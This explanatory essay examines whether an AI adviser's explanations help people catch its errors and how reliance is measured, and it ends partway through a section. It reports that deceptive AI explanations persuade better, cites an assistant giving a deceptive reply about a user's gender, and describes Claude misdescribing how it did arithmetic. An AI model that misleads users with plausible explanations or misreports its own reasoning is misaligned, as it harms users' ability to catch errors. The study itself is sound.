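# Do explanations from an AI adviser help people catch its errors, and does the timing of the explanation matter?

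## What does it mean for an explanation to help someone catch an AI's error?

An AI adviser is a system that recommends an answer to a person who makes the final decision. Doctors use such systems for diagnoses, fact-checkers use them to assess doubtful claims, and many people use them for everyday questions. Advisers built on large language models (programs that generate text, such as ChatGPT) usually give reasons for their answers without being asked. Researchers often study this arrangement with the judge-advisor framework, which comes from older work on advice between people. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the framework as one in which an "advisor" gives an opinion and a "judge" decides what to do with it. One hope behind explanations is that they will help the judge notice the adviser's mistakes.

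In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) used current AI tools to help prepare a wrong answer to the question of whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Most people know that Brazil is big, but few know the population figures. Without an explanation, the answer says only that yes, more than two thirds live there. A user who sees only that can believe it, doubt it, or look up the populations of Brazil and South America.

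When the AI explains the same wrong answer, it says that Brazil is the largest and most populous country on the continent, with over 213 million of its roughly 430 million people, and so holds a significant majority. The explanation reads smoothly, but 213 million is just under half of 430 million, and two thirds would be about 287 million. A reader who stops to divide can use the explanation's own figures to see that the answer is wrong.

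Now suppose the user sees only the "yes" at first, and the reasons appear a minute later. By then the user may have made their own rough guess and may compare the figures with it. Or they may have already accepted the "yes" and may take the figures as confirmation.

### Four outcomes

A recommendation is right or wrong, and the user follows it or rejects it.

| | User follows the advice | User rejects the advice |
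|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | The user benefits from good advice | Underreliance |
| Advice is wrong | Overreliance | The user catches the error |

Overreliance means accepting a wrong recommendation, and underreliance means rejecting a correct one. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) uses more technical terms for the four possible outcomes. Accepting correct advice is "correct adherence" and rejecting it is "detrimental overriding", while accepting wrong advice is "detrimental adherence" and rejecting it is "corrective overriding".

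An explanation helps people catch errors, then, if they reject more of the wrong recommendations when they see the explanation than when they see the recommendation alone. But a user who rejects every recommendation catches every error and also loses all the good advice. So the top row matters too, and experimenters have to keep the two rows separate, whatever numerical measure they use.

Whether people catch an AI's errors is a question about their behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes reliance, which an observer can see in people's decisions, from trust, which is an attitude. Someone can distrust a system and still follow it because they have nothing better, so a questionnaire about trust does not measure whether people catch errors.

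*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) adopts a narrower definition of "overreliance", in which a user overrelies only by abandoning a correct first answer for wrong advice. Somebody who had already guessed "yes" about Brazil, and then agreed with the AI's "yes", would not count. Experimenters can apply this definition only if they ask users for an answer before showing them the advice.

A more serious objection is that the table can be unfair to the user. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine a person who is right 60% of the time with an adviser that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and defers in the rare case where the adviser is wrong, the table records overreliance, even though deferring was plainly the sensible policy. They would instead call reliance appropriate when the user follows whichever of the two is more likely to be right. This is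 a good reason not to read "overreliance" as a criticism of the user. It is a weaker reason not to use the table to judge explanations, because an explanation is meant to give the user information about the particular case that the adviser's track record cannot provide.

The two kinds of mistake can also differ in how much harm they do. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) treats overreliance as the more serious one for community health workers, because a worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on training, supervisors and peers, while a worker who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives an opposite example, a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, which could lead to preventable deaths. Which mistake is worse seems to depend mostly on how good the user's fallback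 is.

One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions and ignore contrary information from elsewhere, even when that information is correct. Early discussion of it centred on aircraft cockpits. Raees and Papangelis list it with complacency and a belief in the system's superiority among the reasons why people accept bad advice. A user can also accept a wrong answer without this bias, simply because they have no information against it. Automation bias can affect how people respond even to a bare "yes", so any effect of an explanation may come on top of an existing tendency to accept the answer.

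### What counts as an explanation

Kim and colleagues use "explanation" in its everyday sense, to mean the supporting details that come with an answer. An explanation gives reasons, in ordinary language, why the answer is correct, but it is not guaranteed to describe how the model arrived at that answer.

Much of the research in explainable AI uses "explanation" differently, to mean an account of what produced the output. This is typically a chart of weighted factors, or a heatmap that colours the words or image regions that most influenced a prediction. Fok and Weld show why this is a different kind of help. In their example, an AI classifies a film review as positive, but the review opens with praise for the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. Highlighting the words of praise may accurately show what influenced the model, but the reader still has to read to the end to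 find out whether the review is positive.

A text can be in plain English without being an explanation in the everyday sense. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a paper on AI-supported fact-checking, the explanations begin by identifying the parts of the evidence "with the most impact" on the system's verdict. Anyone can read that opening, but it shows what influenced the verdict, as a heatmap does.

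Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind the output, and plausible if people find it convincing or close to how they would reason themselves. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that the explanations language models write for their own answers are highly plausible but of questionable faithfulness, partly because a model generates the explanation by the same process as the answer, without access to its own internal workings. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example. Researchers asked the company's model Claude how it had added 36 and 59, and it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. When they traced the computation inside the model, they found parallel paths, one for the rough size of the sum and another for its last digit.

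Such explanations do carry some information. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked other AI models to predict how a model would answer a slightly altered question. Seeing the model's explanations eliminated 11 to 37% of the prediction errors, depending on the model. But about 5 to 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong prediction.

An explanation can help someone check an answer even if it is unfaithful, meaning that it misdescribes how the model reached that answer. Claude's explanation that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 is false, but carrying the 1 is still a good way to check that the sum is 95. Fok and Weld argue that, for a single isolated decision, whether an explanation lets the user verify the answer matters more than whether it is faithful. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation,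 though they too want people to evaluate explanations as arguments rather than treat them as reports of the model's reasoning. Fok and Weld seem to be right about single answers, but faithfulness matters more to a user who wants to predict where the adviser will fail next.

### Checking or persuasion

The hope is that an explanation lets the user check an answer they would otherwise have to take on trust. Fok and Weld's favourite example is a maze, where the AI is asked whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit. If the AI only answers "yes", the user must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the user can trace it and see whether it runs through a wall. NP-complete problems in computer science are similar, in that finding a solution can take exponentially long but checking a proposed one is quick. When answers can be checked this way, even an AI that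 is less accurate than its user can be valuable, because the user keeps the good answers and spends effort only where the AI fails. The explanation need not be complete. Fok and Weld think that drawing 90% of the path might well be enough, since it still makes checking easier.

An argument for a false answer must contain a flaw, because no sound argument leads to a false conclusion. It has to use a false premise, take a step that does not follow, or, where the evidence is only suggestive, leave something out. An explanation gives the user a chance to find that flaw, which an answer alone does not. In the Brazil example, the flaw is a step that simple arithmetic shows to be wrong.

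The pessimistic expectation is based on the fact that an AI adviser's reasons support whatever answer it has given, so a user who receives a wrong answer also receives a case for it. Another wrong answer in Kim and colleagues' materials concerns Port Royal, the pirate haven off Jamaica that sank in an earthquake in 1692. The AI says people cannot scuba dive there because the water is too deep for recreational divers, the conditions are challenging, and archaeologists study the site mainly by means other than diving. In fact, people can dive there. The explanation is wrong about the depth but does not contradict itself, so a reader who does not know the depth cannot find the flaw by reading more carefully.

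Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) warn in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* that an explanation can change what people believe whatever its quality, and that a misleading explanation can consist of correct facts joined in misleading ways. Language models may be especially good at producing such text. Kim and colleagues note that people tend to favour longer and more detailed explanations, and that developers often tune these models on human preferences. This tuning rewards text that satisfies readers, whether or not it makes an error easy to find.

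Under both expectations, people should accept more right recommendations when they see explanations, because good reasons hold up when checked and also persuade. But if explanations mainly enable checking, people will reject more wrong recommendations, and if explanations mainly persuade, people will reject fewer. We can't tell which is happening from an experiment that reports only overall accuracy or only how often people agreed with the AI. Each expectation may well hold for different questions, or for different readers of the same question, as with the Brazil explanation, which helps only readers who do the division.

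### Bare, immediate and delayed

To test whether an explanation helps, an experimenter can present the same recommendation in three ways. Bare advice is the recommendation with no explanation. An immediate explanation appears together with the recommendation. A delayed explanation appears later, such as after a short pause, on a later screen, or after the user has recorded an answer.

Advice without an explanation can still include more than a verdict. In *Show me the evidence*, it also gives the system's certainty as a percentage. Comparing it with explained advice is fair as long as both versions show the same percentage. If only one did, any difference in people's decisions might come from the percentage rather than the explanation.

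To measure what explanations add, studies need to compare people who get explained advice with people who get the same advice without explanations. Comparing explained advice with no AI at all combines the effect of seeing a recommendation with the effect of seeing reasons for it. In reviewing earlier work, Mishra and colleagues separate the effect of AI assistance from any additional effect of explanations over predictions alone. Combining the two can make explanations look much more helpful than they are. Fok and Weld point out that when the AI is much more accurate than its users, anything that makes people agree with it, including blind trust, will raise their scores.

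A simpler problem is that people who work without an AI have no wrong recommendation to catch. If they believe that two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, that is their own mistake. Comparing them with people who have the adviser can show whether it is worth having, but not whether its explanations help people catch its errors.

Delayed explanations should be compared with both immediate explanations and advice alone. The first comparison shows whether timing matters, and the second shows whether a late explanation is better than none. People might catch more errors with a delayed explanation than with an immediate one, but even more with no explanation at all. This would happen if explanations mostly persuade people to accept the advice and late ones are a little less persuasive.

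## How is error-catching measured?

Three rates describe how users respond to each version of the advice. The rejection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that users reject. The recovery rate is the share of wrong recommendations that users replace with the right answer. Agreement with right advice is the share of right recommendations that users follow.

On a yes/no question, rejection and recovery are the same thing, because anyone who rejects a wrong "yes" has answered "no". When there are more possible answers, a person can catch the AI's error by rejecting its answer but fail to recover because they choose another wrong one. For example, a doctor may rightly reject an AI's diagnosis of pneumonia but settle on bronchitis when the patient has a blood clot in the lung.

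### How accuracy can rise while people catch fewer errors

A user can end up with the right answer by following right advice or by recovering from wrong advice. If each question has only one right answer, there is no other way, so:

accuracy = (share of right advice × agreement with it) + (share of wrong advice × recovery rate)

Suppose an AI answers yes/no questions and is right 80% of the time. One group of users sees only the AI's advice, and another sees the same advice with explanations.

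| Invented figures | Bare advice | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice that users accept | 85% | 92% |
| Wrong advice that users accept | 70% | 80% |
| Wrong advice that users catch | 30% | 20% |
| Overall accuracy | 74% | 77.6% |

Out of 1,000 recommendations, 800 are right and 200 are wrong. Without explanations, users accept 680 of the right ones and catch 60 of the wrong ones, for 740 right answers. With explanations, they accept 736 and catch 40, for 776 right answers. Accuracy is 3.6 percentage points higher with explanations, but users catch a third fewer errors.

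This happens because right advice is four times as common as wrong advice, so each point of extra agreement with right advice makes up for four points of lost error-catching. If the AI were right only half the time and users behaved the same way, accuracy would fall from 57.5% to 56%. The two effects cancel out when the AI is right about 59% of the time. Experimenters often choose the mix of right and wrong recommendations themselves, so two teams could observe identical behaviour and report opposite effects on accuracy.

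### Discrimination and response bias

The users in the example accepted more advice of both kinds, right and wrong. Signal detection theory can separate this greater willingness to accept advice from any improvement in their ability to tell right advice from wrong. Researchers developed the theory for tasks like watching a radar screen, where an observer must pick out a faint signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who have to detect inaccurate or unfair outputs from an AI.

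The theory assumes that each recommendation strikes the user as more or less plausible. Right recommendations seem more plausible on average, but there is overlap, since some wrong answers sound good and some right ones sound odd. The user accepts whatever seems more plausible than some personal threshold. If the plausibility of right and wrong recommendations follows two bell curves of equal width, we can use the two acceptance rates to work out how far apart the curves are and where the threshold lies:

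d′ = z(acceptance of right advice) − z(acceptance of wrong advice)

c = −½ × [z(acceptance of right advice) + z(acceptance of wrong advice)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread). For example, z of 50% is 0 and z of 84% is about 1. The distance between the curves, d′, measures discrimination. It is 0 for someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often. The threshold c measures response bias. It is negative for someone who leans towards accepting advice and positive for someone who leans towards rejecting it.

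In the invented example, d′ with bare advice is 1.036 − 0.524, or about 0.51. With explanations it is 1.405 − 0.842, or about 0.56. Discrimination hardly changes, but response bias changes much more, from −0.78 to −1.12, so the explanations mostly made users agree with the advice more often.

To see how little the explanations added, suppose the experimenter had instead just told users that the AI is usually right, and users had lowered their thresholds until they accepted 92% of the right advice, with d′ still at 0.51. They would have accepted about 81% of the wrong advice, compared with 80% when they saw explanations. If the explanations had helped users check the answers, users might, for example, have accepted 92% of the right advice but only 60% of the wrong advice. Their d′ would then have been about 1.15, and they would have caught 40% of the errors.

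People can become more willing to follow an AI's advice for reasons unrelated to whether it is right. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants could see whether the separate parts of an AI's advice agreed. The AI was 75% accurate in both cases, but participants followed its advice more often when the parts agreed.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern very like the invented one, but in AI models. The researchers asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about images, and varied only whether an explanation came with the answer. Plain explanations cut the models' rejection of wrong answers from 42.4% to 29.7%, and their rejection of right answers from 23.3% to 12.6%. Accuracy fell by less than two points. The average threshold shifted clearly towards acceptance, by 0.39, while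 average d′ showed no clear change. The study didn't test how people respond, but it shows that rejection rates can change a lot while accuracy changes little.

A reader needs both the rejection rate, to know how many errors people caught, and d′, to know whether they got better at spotting them. In the invented example, d′ rose slightly but users caught fewer errors, because the change in threshold outweighed the small gain in discrimination.

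### The interaction between explanation and correctness

Researchers report the size of an effect in several units. The invented fall in errors caught, from 30% to 20%, illustrates three of them. Subtracting one rate from the other gives a fall of 10 percentage points. An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another. The odds of catching an error go from 30:70 to 20:80, which is an odds ratio of 0.58. A standardised difference divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation across people. If users' individual catch rates had a standard deviation of 25 points, a 10-point gap would be a standardised difference of 0.4.

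Odds ratios are easy to misread. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an odds ratio of 0.58, meaning that the odds of people adopting a conflicting AI recommendation were about 42% lower for each one-point increase in their confidence in their own answer. That doesn't mean they adopted 42% fewer recommendations. In the invented example, an odds ratio of 0.58 corresponds to catching a third fewer errors.

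To find out whether explanations help people tell right advice from wrong, an experimenter has to test whether explanations change acceptance of right and wrong advice by different amounts. Statisticians call this an interaction between explanation and correctness. If acceptance rises equally for both, the explanations have made the advice more persuasive without helping users see when to doubt it.

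Testing the effects of explanations on right and wrong advice separately is not a substitute for testing the difference between those effects. The rise in acceptance could be statistically significant for right advice but not for wrong advice, even if the two rises were nearly the same size. An experimenter could then mistakenly conclude that explanations work selectively. This is especially likely when the AI is usually right, because the experiment then includes few wrong recommendations.

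The direction of an interaction can also depend on the unit. In the invented example, explanations raise acceptance of right advice by 7 percentage points and of wrong advice by 10, so they seem to have made things worse. On the z scale, the rise is 0.37 for right advice and 0.32 for wrong advice, so they seem to have helped a little. The difference between those two rises is the change in d′. The z scale gives more weight to the rise from 85% to 92% because there is little room left below 100%. When the units disagree like this, it is sensible to conclude that discrimination has barely changed.

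The choice of outcome measure also affects how results look when explanations make people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong. If the experimenter measures acceptance, this appears as two similar rises, with little or no interaction with AI correctness. If the experimenter measures whether the final answer is right, the same behaviour appears as a large interaction, because users do better when the AI is right and worse when it is wrong. A reader who sees only "significant interaction with AI correctness" therefore can't tell whether explanations helped people catch errors.

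*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* tested whether the added effect of seeing an explanation depended on whether the AI's prediction was right, and found no significant difference. This fits the view that explanations don't help people tell right predictions from wrong ones, though a small enough experiment could miss a slight benefit.

If explanations raised acceptance of right advice by 20 points and of wrong advice by 5, the interaction would reflect better discrimination, but users would catch fewer errors. Testing whether people catch more errors therefore also requires comparing how often they accept wrong advice with and without explanations.

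### The same pattern in real data

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. The questions came from eight datasets about overseeing AI systems and checking their answers. For example, people judged whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, or whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it.

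Some people worked alone, and others had one of two kinds of help. In one, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, Google's Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, and left the rest to the person. Shi and colleagues then took the most common answer among three people as the group's answer.

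| Group accuracy, alone → with help | Subtasks from Gemini | Candidate answers from Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% → 64.5% | 62.5% → 61.7% |
| Questions the AI gets wrong | 36.2% → 21.8% | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Questions the AI gets right | up 11.5 points | up 7.3 points |

With Gemini's help, people were more accurate overall but much less accurate on the questions Gemini got wrong. Gemini on its own answered about 63% of the questions correctly. On those questions, its help raised people's accuracy by 11.5 points, which added about 7.3 points to their overall accuracy. On the other 37%, its help lowered their accuracy by 14.4 points, which took away about 5.3, leaving a net gain of 2 points. Of every 100 questions, Gemini got about 37 wrong. People correctly answered about 13 of those when working alone and about 8 with Gemini's help.

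Compared with the other kind of help, Sonnet's help lowered accuracy slightly more on the cases the AI got wrong and raised it less on the rest, so overall accuracy fell by 0.8 points. Both kinds of help were followed by a similarly large drop in people's ability to correct the AI, but the top row of the table shows only that overall accuracy rose with one and fell with the other.

The effect remained when Shi and colleagues scored people individually instead of combining three people's votes. With each dataset given equal weight, accuracy on questions the AI got wrong was 10.8 points lower with Gemini's help and 12.6 points lower with Sonnet's.

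One question illustrates a lost correction. A user asked an assistant which statement about eating disorders matched their demographic group, and the assistant gave an answer that presumed the user was male. When the user asked what gender they were, the assistant replied that it had no information about that. All three people who worked alone recognised this reply as deceptive. Sonnet's leading candidate answer was that the reply was truthful, though the panel also offered the correct answer. Two of the three people who saw the panel chose the wrong answer.

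This is strong evidence that overall accuracy can mislead, but much weaker evidence about explanations. Shi and colleagues compared people who had the AI's help with people who had none, so they can't isolate what the explanations added. They also ran the conditions as separate studies and could not establish that they had assigned people at random. "Questions the AI gets wrong" are those the model answered wrongly when working alone, but people did not always see that answer. For instance, on two of the datasets, the model could search the web when working alone but not when helping people.

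The team also reports correcting two scoring mistakes. On one set of factual questions, the unassisted group at first had about seven answers per question, compared with about three for the assisted groups. Larger groups vote more accurately, and this alone reversed the apparent effect of the help. On another dataset, the software accepted answers only in a strict format and discarded 25.8% of the unassisted answers, but just 0.08% of those given with Gemini's help. Such differences can easily be as large as the effect of an explanation.

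### Counting only the disagreements

Many experimenters use a two-step workflow, where people answer before seeing the advice. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used a procedure with more than one step. Many researchers who collect first answers count only the cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* explains that if someone's first answer already matches the advice, we can't tell from their final answer whether they relied on the AI.

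*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two common rates. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when their own first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong.

Relative self-reliance captures only part of error-catching, because it leaves out the AI's errors that the person made too. Suppose people are right on 65% of the yes/no questions where the AI is wrong, and keep 80% of those right answers after seeing the advice. Their relative self-reliance is 80%, but if nobody changes an answer that already matches the AI's, they end up right on only 52% of these questions. An explanation that helped people notice a mistake they shared with the AI would not raise relative self-reliance.

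The choice of which decisions to count can even change which bias people seem to have. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied signal detection to ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, and counted only cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI. When the AI was right, people switched to its answer 34% of the time. When it was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. Those averages imply a positive c, which indicates a bias towards keeping one's own answer. If the same people's first answers often matched the AI's, counting all recommendations could make them look strongly inclined to agree with it.

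Berger and colleagues also examined 16 conditions in which people had explanations or similar extra information, and found no clear overall pattern in either discrimination or response bias. Many of these explanations were heatmaps, highlighted words or examples, so the result may not carry over to reasons given in ordinary language. One of their datasets shows how response bias alone can affect accuracy. The task was to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 87% of the time, and people working alone were right 51% of the time. Accepting more of the AI's advice would have made people more accurate, even if they couldn't tell when it was wrong.

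Researchers have not agreed on a standard measure. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 16 of the 22 studies reported accuracy, 13 overreliance, 10 relative AI reliance and 9 relative self-reliance. The last three are probably less common in the wider field, because the review left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. Studies may also use the same name for different measures. The review's formula for overreliance divides the number of right answers that people abandoned by the number of all initial disagreements with the AI, including those where the AI was right. Overreliance can therefore fall when the AI becomes more accurate, even if people are just as easily misled when it is wrong.

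Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, instead propose defining overreliance and underreliance by comparison with an ideal reasoner who has the same information as the person. When the person and the AI disagree, siding with the AI more often than the ideal reasoner would is overreliance, and siding with it less often is underreliance. They then separate the score people lose by following the AI too often or too rarely from the score they lose by following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss.

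For example, suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes/no questions, the AI is right on 60 of them, and the evidence is good enough for an ideal reasoner to tell which 60. The ideal reasoner sides with the AI on those 60 and scores 100. A person who also sides with the AI 60 times, but picks the questions at random, would score 52 on average, less than the 60 they would score by always following the AI. By this definition, the person neither overrelies nor underrelies on the AI, and all 48 lost points are discrimination loss.

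Guo and colleagues argue that the usual definition leads to contradictions. When people using an AI do worse than the AI alone, researchers tend to conclude that they underrely on it, and then find that most of the lost score came from accepting wrong advice. Their framework handles this well and gives less weight to mistakes in close calls. But it can't replace the rejection rate, because a person's overall tendency to side with the AI doesn't show how many errors they caught. Guo and colleagues also treat an explanation as a reworking of information already in the question and the recommendation, from which an ideal reasoner would learn nothing new. That seems reasonable for a heatmap, but less so for the Brazil explanation, which contains population figures that the reader may not know.

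### Why agreement, switching and trust are poor stand-ins

The simplest behavioural measure is how often people end up agreeing with the AI. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows why this is a poor measure of error-catching. Suppose an AI is right on six of nine yes/no questions and a user follows it on six, an agreement rate of 66.7%. The user scores nine out of nine if those are the six the AI got right, but only three out of nine if they include all three wrong answers.

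A switch to the AI's answer shows that the advice changed someone's mind, but a researcher who counts every switch as a success will include people who abandoned a right answer for a wrong one. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports switches to right and wrong answers separately. Among participants with experience of AI who saw text explanations, 51.1% switched when they were wrong and the AI was right, and 36.9% switched when they were right and the AI was wrong. Among participants without such experience who saw text explanations, 73.3% switched when they were right and the AI was wrong.

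Self-reports measure error-catching even less directly. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares a chat assistant with a dashboard for industrial decisions, measures "intended reliance", meaning people's stated willingness to use the system for later tasks. This is a reasonable way to compare two tools, but it doesn't measure how many wrong recommendations people would reject.

People can also become more confident in their decisions without making better ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants' average confidence stayed about the same when they saw the AI's prediction (3.66 before and 3.61 after), then rose to 3.81 when they saw the explanation. Their accuracy, however, was no higher than with the prediction alone. Measuring only confidence would have made the explanations look helpful.

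## Do people catch more errors when an explanation comes with the advice?

By 2020, several experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that these gains had appeared only where the AI alone was more accurate than both the people and the best human–AI team. The gains might therefore have come from people agreeing with the AI more often, without using the explanations to check its advice.

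In experiments on three datasets, people worked with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Together they did better than either the person or the AI alone, but no better with explanations than without. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

### Pooled results

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. As *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises their results, people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Compared with the better one alone, the pair tended to do worse on decisions and better when creating content. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear overall effect. Explanations did not reliably help the pair outperform its better member.

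Expecting people with AI advice to outperform the AI alone is a demanding standard, and it can hide a benefit of explanations. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and people score 84% with its advice alone and 87% when it also gives explanations. The explanations added three points, but both groups fall short of the AI's 90%.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the same research in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and argued that most of the studies gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. In a typical study, participants judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and never found out which of their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions with this feedback.

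When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by a standardised difference of 0.31 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.48). With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, though the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. Feedback may help people learn which kinds of reasons tend to accompany mistakes. But no study varied the feedback itself, and only 24 of the 370 comparisons involved both feedback and explanations, so the difference could easily come from something else about those studies.

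*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) compares advice that comes with an explanation to advice without one. Across 7,706 participants, explanations raised accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). That would be about one percentage point if individual scores had a standard deviation of 12 points. Explained advice raised accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no AI, so most of the benefit seems to come from the recommendation.

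Even the small gain may be an overestimate. In the studies that Haag rated as having a low risk of bias, the gain was 0.05 and not statistically significant, while in those with a high risk it was 0.28. The studies also used the kinds of explanation common in explainable AI: weighted factors, similar examples, and what would have to change for the AI to predict something else. Haag pooled overall accuracy, so we still need experiments that report accuracy separately for right and wrong advice.

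### Explanations of right and wrong answers

Kim and colleagues ran the most informative of these experiments on answers from language models. They wrote 32 factual questions, each with two possible answers, based on children's books of surprising facts, and tried them on 50 people. They kept the 12 that fewer than half got right, so that participants in the experiment would have a reason to use the AI.

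For each question, the researchers asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer was correct, and separately why the wrong answer was correct. They made the answer-only version by deleting the explanation. They attributed the responses to "Theta", a fictional AI system similar to ChatGPT.

They then gave 308 adults in the United States eight questions each, with Theta's answers. Four of the eight answers were wrong, but participants didn't know this and got no feedback. Answers came with an explanation, three clickable links to sources, both, or neither, and each participant saw each of these combinations once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. Participants could open the links but were told not to search the web themselves.

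| | Bare answer | Explanation | Sources | Explanation and sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice that people accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong advice that people rejected | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |

People caught about 27 of every 100 wrong answers without an explanation and about 20 with one, averaged over the conditions with and without sources. Without sources, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and lowered rejection of wrong ones by 4.6. With sources, they raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 points and lowered rejection of wrong ones by 8.7.

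Explanations probably did reduce error-catching in this experiment, but the size of the reduction is uncertain. Kim and colleagues report a clear statistical result for right answers without sources (p = 0.002), but no separate test for wrong answers. A rough calculation that treats every response as independent puts the average change between a fall of 11 points and a fall of 2 (95% interval). For answers without sources, the interval runs from a fall of 11 points to a rise of 2.

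Kim and colleagues report a significant interaction between explanations and the AI's correctness when the outcome is whether the participant's final answer was right. Explanations could produce that result just by making people agree with the AI more often, since this would raise accuracy when the AI is right and lower it when the AI is wrong. They report no significant interaction when the outcome is agreement with the AI.

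Signal detection measures calculated from the percentages show a similar pattern. Explanations shifted the threshold c towards acceptance by about 0.25, with or without sources. Discrimination (d′) rose from −0.33 to −0.17 without sources and fell from 0.15 to 0.10 with them. The negative values mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, as might be expected, since the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

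The explanations didn't help participants tell right answers from wrong ones, perhaps because participants found both equally well justified. On a seven-point scale of how well Theta justified its answer, they gave explained answers 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong.

Explanations also made people more confident when Theta was wrong. Without sources, average confidence rose from 4.92 to 5.47 out of seven, and the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65.3% to 27.6%. Participants never saw replies to their follow-up questions. In an ordinary chatbot conversation, a follow-up question might expose the mistake, so people who are satisfied with an explanation could miss another chance to catch it.

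Some people were suspicious of any answer that came without reasons. In comments at the end, 28 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation. This suspicion helps people catch some errors, but it also leads them to reject good advice, because they are reacting to the missing explanation rather than to a flaw in the answer.

### Sources and contradictions

Sources had a different effect from explanations. When Theta gave no explanation, adding sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6.2 points and rejection of wrong ones by 10 points. People were thus better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and for sources the interaction was significant when the outcome was agreement (p = 0.002). People caught the most errors when they had sources and no explanation.

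The links came from Perplexity AI, a search engine built on language models. They led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, even when Theta's answer was wrong. A participant who opened one could therefore find evidence against a wrong answer, whereas an explanation of that answer gave reasons to believe it. The links would presumably help less if the sources were poor, or if the AI chose them to support its mistake.

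However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link rejected its answer 37% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but opened none. People chose whether to click, so those who did may already have been more careful or doubtful.

The third feature, which Kim and colleagues didn't plan, was self-contradiction. They found it in 3 of ChatGPT's 12 explanations for wrong answers. One was the Brazil explanation. Another said that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. The third said that the platypus is the only mammal that doesn't give birth to live young, then mentioned echidnas as another.

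| Wrong answers | Share that people rejected |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 26.8% |
| Explanation without a contradiction | 16.7% |
| Explanation with a contradiction | 30.3% |

People rejected almost twice as many wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself as when it didn't (p = 0.002). One participant wrote that the Brazilian figures worked out to closer to 50% than two thirds. So some people check explanations and act on what they find.

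It is much less clear that contradictory explanations were better than none. The difference is only 3.5 points. The figure for contradictory explanations comes from 155 responses to three questions, while the figure for no explanation covers all twelve. If the wrong answers to those three questions were easier to doubt, people might have rejected just as many of them without an explanation. The fairest test would compare the same three questions with and without their explanations.

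The 30.3% is also low in absolute terms. About seven times in ten, people accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted, even though the explanations were under 180 words long and the researchers expected most people to be able to notice the contradictions.

### When a wrong prediction has good reasons

Many AI advisers make predictions from incomplete information rather than answer factual questions that someone could look up. A prediction can turn out wrong even if the reasoning behind it is sensible. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested explanations of such predictions with 320 people recruited online.

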